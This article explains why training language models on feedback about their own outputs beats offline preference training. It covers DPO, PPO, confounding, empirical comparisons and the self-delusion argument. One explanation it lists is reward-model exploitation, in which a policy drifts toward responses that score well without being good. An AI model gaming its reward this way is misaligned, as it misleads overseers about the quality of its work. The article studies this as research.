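# Why on-policy feedback helps align language models: confounding and the rival explanations

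## Online training, offline training and confounders

On-policy feedback is a judgement of a response that a language model has just produced, rather than one from an older copy of the model, another model or a person. Developers use it to align language models, which means training them to follow instructions, stay truthful and avoid harm. Models that learn from judgements of their own current output usually end up better than models that learn from a fixed collection of judged text. This holds even when both kinds of training start from the same human judgements, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation comes from the statistics of cause and effect, so weighing the explanations requires knowing how the training works and what statisticians mean by a confounder.

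### Learning from demonstrations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats π as a policy in the sense of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. An on-policy sample is a response drawn from the current π. Once training changes π, that response is slightly out of date.

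Pretraining fits π to a huge body of text. Predicting the next token of a web page differs from following an instruction, so developers then use supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, from which later training starts.

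### Learning from preference pairs, by two routes

Judgements of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, with a label saying that y⁺ is better. To turn labels into mathematics, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality score, or reward, r(x, y), and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

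P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula is a simplification, because no single score can represent a cycle of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The older route from pairs to a better policy is online. Developers first fit a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the pairs. Then a loop begins in which the policy produces responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The loop pursues the KL-regularized objective:

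maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could move toward kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress that even measuring this penalty requires on-policy samples, because the average is over the policy's own responses.

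The offline route skips both the reward model and the sampling. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, one policy maximises the objective exactly:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for the reward instead:

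r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What is left contains nothing but probabilities that the policy and the reference model supply. Writing s(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for the policy's implicit reward, the DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

and training minimises its average over a fixed dataset. It is the reward model's loss again, with the policy in the reward model's place.

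To see what one update does, suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt: A with probability 0.20, B with 0.30 and C with 0.50. A is labeled better than B. Take β = 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The gradient step pushes A up and B down with a weight of σ( s(B) − s(A) ), which is 0.5 here and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. With a learning rate of 1, the step adds 0.5 to the model's raw score for A (the number from which it computes the probability) and subtracts 0.5 from the score for B. The new probabilities are 0.326 for A, 0.180 for B and 0.494 for C. The implicit rewards are now +0.488 for A and −0.512 for B, a gap of 1, so the policy predicts the label with a probability of 73%. The loss has dropped to 0.313, and the next step on the same pair will have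 a weight of 0.27.

C's probability has barely changed, and only because probabilities must sum to one. Yet C makes up half of what this model writes. If the developer had drawn pairs of responses from the model before the update, three in four would have included C. In a real network the responses also share parameters, so an update on A and B can shift C's probability as well, in a direction the developer has not checked with any label.

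A developer can apply the DPO loss to old data or to pairs that the current policy has just produced. The same is true of IPO, a closely related method that uses a squared error to pull the gap towards a fixed target. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this flexibility to run a controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their online and offline versions both use the IPO loss and differ only in whether the responses come from the policy itself or from a fixed dataset.

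### Three arrangements under one name

Researchers use "on-policy" for several set-ups that differ in who or what judges the responses. In the standard pipeline, a reward model fitted to previously collected comparison pairs scores the responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels. The policy's responses during PPO were new, but their scores were all derived from the earlier human comparisons.

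A developer can also get fresh labels for the new text. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which people compare outputs from the current best policy, and developers use the comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Human labels are expensive, so *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses another language model as the labeller. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy produces two responses at each training step, the labelling model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with a loss such as DPO or IPO.

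On some tasks, a checker or an environment can judge the model's output. Software tests can run a program the model wrote, a verifier can compare its answer with the correct one, or a website can respond to its click. This feedback, like new labels from people or an AI annotator, adds information that the old preference pairs lacked, while a fixed reward model adds none.

Discussions of on-policy training often mix up who judges the text with who wrote it and how fresh it is. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from a different model, aya-3B, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had brought wins in 10 of 14 settings. In the asynchronous method of *Faster, More Efficient RLHF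 through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, the model trains on samples it generated a moment ago while it generates new ones, so the text is its own but slightly stale. DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues outline it, starts from responses that the reference model wrote, which are the model's own at the start of training but become less so as the model changes. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, whose text may never have been the model's own.

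### Confounders, and the difference between seeing and setting

Medicine has a well-known case of data that mislead about what an action does. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, retell a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78.0%), and a less invasive operation through a small puncture succeeded in 289 of 350 (82.6%). The puncture looks better overall, but open surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93.1% versus 86.7%) and among those with large or multiple stones (73.0% versus 68.8%).

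The reversal comes from how doctors assigned the treatments. About three quarters of the patients with small stones had the puncture, and about three quarters of those with large stones had open surgery. Large stones are harder to remove by either method, so stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. A variable that influences both an action and its outcome is called a confounder, and it makes their correlation a misleading measure of the action's effect.

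Statisticians write P(o|a) for the probability of an outcome o among cases where someone *saw* the action a happen, and P(o|do(a)) for its probability when someone *sets* the action from outside, whatever would normally have caused it. With s for stone size, the two are

P(o|a) = Σ P(o|a, s) · P(s|a)

P(o|do(a)) = Σ P(o|a, s) · P(s)

where Σ adds up the two sizes. The only change is in the weights. Seeing that a patient had open surgery makes large stones likelier, whereas sending a patient to open surgery does nothing to the stones. Lu (2023), in *Causal Confirmation Measures*, explains the correction as a matter of replacing the first set of weights with the second. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones. Open surgery then comes out at 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, or 83.3%, and the puncture at 77.9%. The ranking flips.

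Nobody can tell from the counts alone when to make this correction. In another of Lu's examples, a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, which moves patients from one group to the other, so holding the groups fixed would hide the benefit. The correction requires either an assumption about what causes what or an experiment. Sheehan and Didelez (2019), in *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, note that a randomised trial measures P(o|do(a)), provided that everyone follows their assigned treatment. In their example, stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but washing the fingers does not protect against it.

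For a language model, the action is the text it produces and the outcome is whatever follows, such as a reader's verdict. Human authors often choose their words because of something they don't write down. Suppose a set of medical notes recommends a drug only to patients with a certain test result, but omits the result. In the notes, patients who are recommended the drug tend to recover. A model that recommends the drug without having seen any test result cannot assume that its patients will too. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model must therefore treat its own output as an intervention to avoid self-delusion, the error of taking its own words as evidence about facts it never observed.

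### Why the advantage is a puzzle

Sampling from the model unsurprisingly helps when fresh labels or a checker judge the samples, because the learner receives more information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) supports this with a proof of an exponential separation between methods that collect new data after each update and any offline method that samples only from the starting model.

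Online training's advantage is hardest to explain when the reward model is fixed. Tang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally assumes access to the true reward during interaction, which gives online learning an obvious edge. In this case, the online learner has only an imperfect reward model, fitted to the same preference pairs on which the offline learner trains directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from the policy cannot create information about what people want. Early results were consistent with online training having no advantage. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO as good as PPO or better. Later comparisons have still mostly favoured online training.

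Researchers have proposed six explanations for why on-policy feedback helps, and some fit training with fresh labels better than training with a fixed reward model. On the causal-confounding view, a fixed dataset reflects things its writers knew but the model cannot see, so it teaches P(o|a), while feedback on the model's own samples teaches P(o|do(a)). The distribution-shift view is that a model trained to continue other authors' text encounters unfamiliar text when it has to continue its own, and on-policy samples give it practice at this. Song and colleagues emphasise coverage, since a fixed dataset omits many responses that the trained policy could produce, and an offline loss does not control what happens to them. A fourth explanation is exploration, where sampling produces responses of uncertain value, some of which prove better than anything in the dataset. A fifth is reward-model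 exploitation, where the policy drifts towards responses that score well without being good, until fresh judgements of those responses correct the score. Swamy and colleagues favour the view that judging is easier to learn than writing, so the same pairs yield a good judge sooner than a good writer, and sampling then finds responses that the judge rates highly.

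## How large the gap between online and offline training is

The size of the gap these explanations must account for depends on the comparison. When online and offline learners share a loss, a starting model and a source of labels, the online learner usually leads, but the size of its lead varies from task to task. Many studies also change the learning algorithm, the judge or the amount of information, and their results range from no gap to more than 40 percentage points.

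### One loss and one set of labels

Tang and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these comparisons. They used four public sets of preference pairs: summaries from OpenAI, dialogues about helpfulness and about harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic, and chats from Chat Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. In place of human judges, they used a "golden" model with 11 billion parameters, fitted to the original labels. They relabeled every pair with this model and from then on treated its judgments as the truth.

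The offline learner trained directly on these pairs, while the online learner trained on its own samples, which were judged by a smaller preference model fitted to the same pairs. The policies and the smaller preference model were Google's T5X networks with 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues scored each policy by its win rate, the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred its response to that of a fixed opponent. The opponent was strong because it had trained online against the golden model itself.

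Policies are hard to compare when one has moved much further from the reference model than the other, so Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the reference model for checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. For both online and offline training, the win rate first rose with KL and later fell, the usual sign of over-optimization. At equal KL, the online policies generally won more often. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a lot on summarization and helpfulness and by less on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

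Poor tuning of the offline learner is unlikely to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three regularization strengths and runs of up to 20,000 steps for the offline learner, then pooled the results to find its best performance at each KL. The online learner used a single configuration and 4,000 training steps throughout. However, that configuration came partly from earlier work that included extensive tuning on summarization, one of the two tasks with a large gap.

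Tang and colleagues treated KL as the budget and did not match compute, although online training also has to generate text and fit a second network. KL does not measure computing cost, so a developer with a fixed number of GPU hours cannot tell from these curves which method is better. The prompts also came from the training data, so the results do not show how large the gap is on new prompts.

Most of the exceptions involve Chat Arena. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler loss, Best-of-2, which raises the probability of the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. The gap persisted on the other tasks, but on Chat Arena online and offline training performed about equally, and offline training was slightly better at high KL. The two also performed similarly on Chat Arena with the IPO loss and 3-billion-parameter policies. On the other tasks, scaling the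 policy up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly, and it is unclear whether even larger policies would close it. Swamy and colleagues used the same optimizer for online and offline training and also found that online training performed better.

### DPO against PPO

In 2024 most developers chose between two complete training pipelines: DPO on a fixed dataset, or a reward model followed by PPO. DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known chatbots were trained with reward models. To find out why, Xu, Fu and colleagues (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024) tested both pipelines on dialogue, safety and programming.

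The dialogue experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, trained on 170,000 human comparisons. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave the fine-tuned starting model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but in each round samples responses from the latest model and labels them with a reward model, reached 0.678. About 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO therefore closed when the model trained on its own responses, with the loss unchanged. The margins looked modest when GPT-4 compared answers directly. It preferred PPO to DPO on 42% of prompts and DPO to PPO on 30%, with ties on the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO led by 36% to 28%.

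The safety results show how much an offline baseline can depend on its preparation. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Xu and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the text this model wrote and the text in the preference pairs, so they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, which raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then dropping those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Together, these steps reduced the gap with PPO from 44 points to 4 without any new samples.

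The last of those steps lowered DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. PPO scored 1.69 with no special preparation and 4.47 after the same extra fine-tuning. Iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.9%, but its helpfulness score also stayed low, near −3. On this dataset, good offline preparation nearly closed the gap in safety but left a large one in helpfulness.

PPO also needed adjustments to work well on programming problems. On the APPS benchmark, Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of five generated programs passed the tests. A 34-billion-parameter code model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after supervised fine-tuning, but only 18.0% after plain PPO with small batches. Normalizing the reward signal, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised PPO's result to 44.4%. Testing PPO without these adjustments would have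 made online training look harmful. The adjustments mattered much less on dialogue, where even plain PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO.

The programming results also suggest that on-policy text is not sufficient. For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled programs from the starting model, labeled them with software tests, and used the dataset's solutions where every sample failed. The test labels were nearly perfect and most of the text was the model's own, yet the 34-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 38.6% to 34.2%. On the harder CodeContests problems, offline DPO solved none and wrote meaningless fragments, while supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The zero score is better evidence of a failed training run than of the best that offline data can do. Xu and colleagues write that PPO wins in all cases, but on APPS their 7-billion-parameter model did no better with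 PPO (29.4%) than with supervised fine-tuning (30.0%).

### When fresh samples pay

Part of this unevenness may come from how far the policy has to move from the reference model. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when on-policy sampling helps if the reward model is fixed. They built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In one, the shortest response was best, and the reference model seldom wrote such short responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model produced very often.

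They then varied only how fresh the samples were. PPO always updated on 64 responses at a time, but it sampled from 64 to 256 responses at once from the current policy. When it sampled more than 64, the later updates used responses from an older copy of the policy. Fresher samples helped the policy learn to give short responses in fewer steps when those were best, but made no significant difference when responses of average length were best.

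A third task made the preference data unrepresentative by cutting 95% of the responses to much shorter, random lengths. The advantage of fresh samples, measured by the reward model's score at a given step, was larger here than in the first task. Online DPO likewise learned faster than offline DPO and ended up better on the two tasks that required short responses, and all the methods performed alike on the task that required responses of average length.

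Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference data to resemble the harder tasks, because people tend to prefer responses much longer than those a reference model usually writes. They checked this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Fresher samples again produced a higher true reward.

These experiments also show that on-policy training can work with samples from a slightly older version of the policy. PPO could take eight updates on each sample about as safely as one, because it discounts samples that have become too unlike the current policy. A simpler method, which imitates the best of several samples, improved with a second update on each batch but did worse with many more. The asynchronous training in *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* depends on some tolerance for older samples.

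Among offline methods, those that lower the probability of the worse response, such as DPO, beat those that only imitate the better one, again mainly when good responses were rare under the reference model. Comparing online training with an offline method that only imitates preferred answers will therefore exaggerate the benefit of going online. Tajwar and colleagues found that the benefits of on-policy sampling and of lowering the probability of worse responses are complementary. In the tasks that called for short responses, on-policy DPO outperformed both offline DPO and PPO.

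### When the labels are new as well

The widest margins of 2024 in human ratings came from a study by Guo and colleagues, in which the online and offline arms differed in both the labeller and the responses labelled. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2. In the online arm, a much larger PaLM 2 labelled the small model's own responses. The offline arm used human labels that others had collected earlier for responses from other models.

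Human raters then compared the best online and offline checkpoints. On summaries, they preferred online DPO 63.7% of the time and offline DPO 7.7%, and the rest were ties. The figures were 58.6% to 20.2% for helpfulness and 60.3% to 3.8% for harmlessness. The gap remained with IPO and SLiC, two other losses for preference pairs. On summaries, online IPO beat offline IPO 64.8% to 3.7%, and online SLiC beat offline SLiC 71.4% to 1.6%.

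Offline DPO overfitted in these experiments. Its win rate over the starting model, as judged by a language model, dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while the online version's kept improving. Guo and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each for the human comparison, so late overfitting cannot explain the result. The large model's labels might explain it, since they added new information and may also have been more consistent than those of many human annotators.

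One of their own results suggests that on-policy sampling explains only part of online DPO's advantage. Raters chose among summaries from online DPO, offline DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods, one with a reward model trained on human labels and the other with one trained on AI labels. Online DPO won 58% of these comparisons, and no other method won more than 7%. Both reinforcement-learning methods also sampled from the current policy, so the difference between them and online DPO must come from the judge, the learning algorithm or the tuning.

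### Programs as judges

Since 2025, much on-policy training has used tasks whose answers a program can check. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen-3.5, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3 among the open-weight models that rely on such training for reasoning. The paper's own system sends new weights to the text-generating machines without pausing them, which keeps the samples nearly on-policy. Wide use does not show how large the gap between online and offline training is, though, and the experiments that come closer to measuring it have their own complications.

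In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simplified method, with no learned reward model or KL penalty, to train reasoning models to reach correct answers with less text. The model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, a program keeps those that are correct and shorter than a set limit, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises their probability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 59.0% accuracy with 10,178 tokens per answer to 59.9% with 2,186. A model with 7 billion parameters lost half a percentage point of accuracy, ending at 72.8%, while its answers shrank by 70%.

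Rival reinforcement-learning methods generally lost more accuracy or shortened answers less. L1, which gave the shortest answers of these rivals at the larger model size, used slightly fewer tokens but scored only 67.3%. These rivals also learn from their own samples, so the results mainly show that a plain imitation loss can compete with reinforcement learning when the model wrote the training text itself. Zhao and colleagues also examined the source of the training data, and they credit on-policy data for most of the method's effectiveness.

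Supervised fine-tuning on text the model had not written did much worse than reinforcement learning when Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared them in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial fine-tuning, then continued in two ways with equal compute: more fine-tuning on fixed examples, or reinforcement learning (PPO) on the model's own attempts, which a program checked. One task was a card game where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The starting model solved 11.5% of the problems in the text version under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, and further fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

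The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The models were trained on compass directions and tested on "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. A model that keeps answering "north" when the rules call for "left" will get almost everything wrong, so the drop probably reflects a rigid answer format more than a lost ability to navigate. But format can't explain the whole gap, because fine-tuning also did worse when the rules stayed the same and only the cities changed. In that test, reinforcement learning raised the rate of completed routes from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 11.1%.

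Although compute was equal, the model trained with reinforcement learning got more information, because it saw the checker's response to a wrong answer and could try again. With ten such steps, success in the card game under the new rule rose by 6 points, and with a single step it rose by less than half a point. Much of the improvement therefore depended on repeated feedback within a problem, which fixed examples do not provide. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed when they skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the base model's rambling answers received no usable reward. It also could not restore performance under new rules once fine-tuning had gone too far.

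### Offline training that works

Training text from a stronger model can sometimes be good enough to make up for being off-policy. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites earlier findings that relatively small models can learn reasoning better by imitating a stronger model's solutions than through reinforcement learning. It adds that what they learn this way may transfer less well to new kinds of problems, and proposes filtering the training data to reduce that difference.

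A more direct challenge comes from programming. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained six code models with reinforcement learning without sampling from them during training. Their data were 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted for 609 problems, with the recorded result of running each one. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed its tests, −0.1 if it failed them, and −1 if it did not compile. Each group of four programs contained at least one success and one failure, and training raised or lowered each program's probability according to its reward relative to the group.

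On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the first-attempt success rate rose by 48% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and by 15% and 31% for two of the larger ones. Training took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours on a single GPU. Performance also improved on APPS, though one of the six models did not progress beyond the introductory problems. These clear gains came from training on text that the model did not write, on the kind of task where offline DPO had scored zero in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

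Anand and colleagues compare their smallest model, trained offline, with two earlier reinforcement-learning systems, CodeRL and PPOCoder, and report larger gains on APPS. Those systems started from different models and used different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sampling, and online training might still have done better. Offline training was also unstable: the smallest model peaked after four passes through the data and solved no problems by the seventh. Similar collapses occurred in all three model families.

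Anand and colleagues offer a reason for their success with offline training that fits the results of Tajwar and colleagues. Code models learn from enormous amounts of human code, so human submissions may already resemble what the models would write. That would make the submissions nearly on-policy, even though no policy produced them, and would explain why offline training does well here. Anand and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's results were modest, reaching only 9% on MBPP, because its pretraining code was less similar to the submissions.

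The table below brings the results together. The sizes are not on a common scale, since the studies use different judges and starting models.

| Setting | Arrangement of feedback | Size of gap | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: four preference datasets | Own samples with a fixed preference model, against fixed pairs; same source of labels | Online better at equal KL and at its peak; large on two datasets, smaller on two | Chat Arena: about level with the Best-of-2 loss or a 3-billion-parameter policy |
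| Xu and colleagues: dialogue | PPO with a fixed reward model, against DPO on fixed pairs | GPT-4 prefers PPO 42% to 30% | 36% to 28% against iterative DPO |
| Xu and colleagues: safety | As for dialogue | 99.5% safe answers against 55.4% | Offline DPO reaches 95.8% after preparation, but loses helpfulness |
| Xu and colleagues: CodeContests | PPO with software tests, against DPO on fixed programs | 22.4% solved against 0% | Supervised fine-tuning solves 15.2%, and matches PPO on APPS at 7 billion parameters |
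| Tajwar and colleagues: length tasks | Fresher against staler samples; same reward model | Faster learning when good responses are rare | No significant difference when they are common |
| Guo and colleagues: summaries and dialogue | Own samples with new AI labels, against fixed pairs with human labels | Raters prefer online DPO 59–64% to 4–20% | Two other online methods each win at most 7% of four-way contests |
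| Zhao and colleagues: shorter reasoning | Own solutions, filtered by a program | 70–80% less text at similar accuracy | Reinforcement-learning rivals were on-policy too |
| Chu and colleagues: card game, new rule | Own attempts with a checker, against fixed examples; equal compute | 15.0% solved against 3.4% | Little gain with one checking step; failure without initial fine-tuning |
| Anand and colleagues: code | Human programs with recorded test results; no sampling | No matched online arm; offline gains of 15–48% in three models | Collapse after long training |

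## The confounding view: a model takes its own words as evidence

On the confounding view, adding more offline records of the same kind would not fully close the gap between offline and on-policy training, because the new records would still omit what their authors knew. If offline training fell short only because its data were too few or too stale, enough good records would close the gap.

The idea is older than large language models. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, imagine a statistician who fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate a new dataset. She would not update the model on the simulated data, because they reflect only what the model already contained. If whoever supplied the original data then reads her simulation and sends back new data that depend on it, she should update on the reply but still not on the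 simulation. A model that treats everything in this exchange as an observation would mistakenly update on its own simulation too.

### A prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

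Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. A model that fits the records perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can work out where the prize is:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) · P(θ=1) / P(a=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

It therefore predicts the prize with probability 1, and it is right every time.

Now the model has to choose. It samples from its own probabilities, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. The record so far looks exactly like one in which the expert opened box 1, so the model again predicts the prize with probability 1. But a coin toss carries no information about where the prize is. The right calculation leaves the probabilities of θ as they were:

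P(prize | do(a=1)) = P(prize | θ=1, a=1) · P(θ=1) + P(prize | θ=2, a=1) · P(θ=2) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is the same correction that reversed the ranking of the kidney-stone treatments, except that it adjusts for the location of the prize instead of stone size. The model predicts the expert perfectly, but its predictions about itself are wrong half the time.

We can't tell from the records alone that a correction is necessary, because they would look the same if it weren't. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box somehow caused the prize to be in it, a prediction of 1 would be right for the model's choices too.

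### Five slot machines

When a model makes several choices in a row, self-delusion also affects its later choices. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed bandit, a set of five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model is given the pulls and the payouts, but not which arm is best.

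Suppose the model starts by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. Each arm had a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Conditioning treats both the pull and the missing payout as evidence:

- Arm 3: 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030
- Each other arm: 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015
- New probability for arm 3: 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33

Intervening leaves out the factor for the pull, because the model chose it without knowing the best arm:

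- Arm 3: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05
- Each other arm: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15
- New probability for arm 3: 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08

Under conditioning, a failure makes arm 3 look better. A pull by the expert would favour arm 3 over any other arm by 6 to 1, and a missing payout counts against it by only 3 to 1, so every unrewarded pull doubles the odds. A second failure in a row would raise the probability to 0.50 and a third to 0.67, so each pull makes the model more likely to pull the arm again.

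Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, where arm 1 is the best. In one conditioning run, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times, received five payouts and never tried arm 1. It settled on arm 2 in another run and happened to settle on arm 1 in the third. In all three runs that used intervening, the model tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling arm 1.

Intervening avoids the false inference, but it can be a slow way to learn. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), also by Ortega and Braun, describes a case in which the best possible learner identifies its environment in k steps. In the same case, a learner that follows the intervention rule picks at random between two actions at every step and takes exponentially longer.

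### From slot machines to sentences

For a language model, actions and observations are both tokens. The hidden variable θ is whatever the writer knew, felt or intended but left off the page. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a person supplies the first and third words, x₁ and x₃, and the model supplies the second, x₂. Before predicting the fourth word, the model has to weigh the possible values of θ. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", the two ways of doing so are:

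Conditioning: P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁|θ) · P(x₂|θ, x₁) · P(x₃|θ, x₁, x₂)

Intervening: P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁|θ) · P(x₃|θ, x₁, x₂)

The two versions differ only in the factor for the model's own word. A model trained purely to predict text has learned the first version, because people wrote every word it trained on.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper. The model is uncertain and happens to produce "Maxwell", so the text it must continue now names Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences have usually checked, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author and adds claims that fit.

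To illustrate how large the error could be with invented numbers, suppose the model gave each of ten candidates a 10% probability, and people who name a paper's author in print are right 95% of the time. After writing "Maxwell", the model would continue as though the name had a 95% chance of being right, when the true chance is still 10%. On this account, the first wrong name is an ordinary guess, and self-delusion explains why the model then builds on it. Douglas and colleagues gave the example as an illustration and did not test it on a language model.

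### An expert who responds to the model's own moves

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model practises on a task whose hidden variable the expert knows. At each step it gives a probability to every action the expert might take, then samples an action of its own. The expert looks at the history so far, including the model's earlier mistakes, and reveals what they would do now. Training penalizes the model by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's answer. The history then continues with the model's own action and its real outcome, without the expert's answer. The teaching is counterfactual because the penalty depends on what the expert would have done, regardless of which action the model took.

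The bandit example shows why this works. In some practice sessions, the model's first pull is arm 3 and gives no reward. Because the model chose without knowing the best arm, arm 3 is the best in only 1 out of 13 of these sessions. The expert therefore recommends it for the next pull about 14% of the time, and the model learns to give it that probability. In the expert's records, an unrewarded pull of arm 3 is followed by another about 27% of the time, because the expert often had good reason to choose it.

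The general proof uses the same fact. The probability of a practice session is the product of three parts: the probability of θ, the probabilities of the model's actions and the probabilities of the outcomes. The model's actions depend only on the visible history, so their probabilities are the same for every value of θ and cancel when comparing values. This leaves the intervention formula. With enough practice, and a network flexible enough to represent the solution, the model learns to treat its own past actions as interventions.

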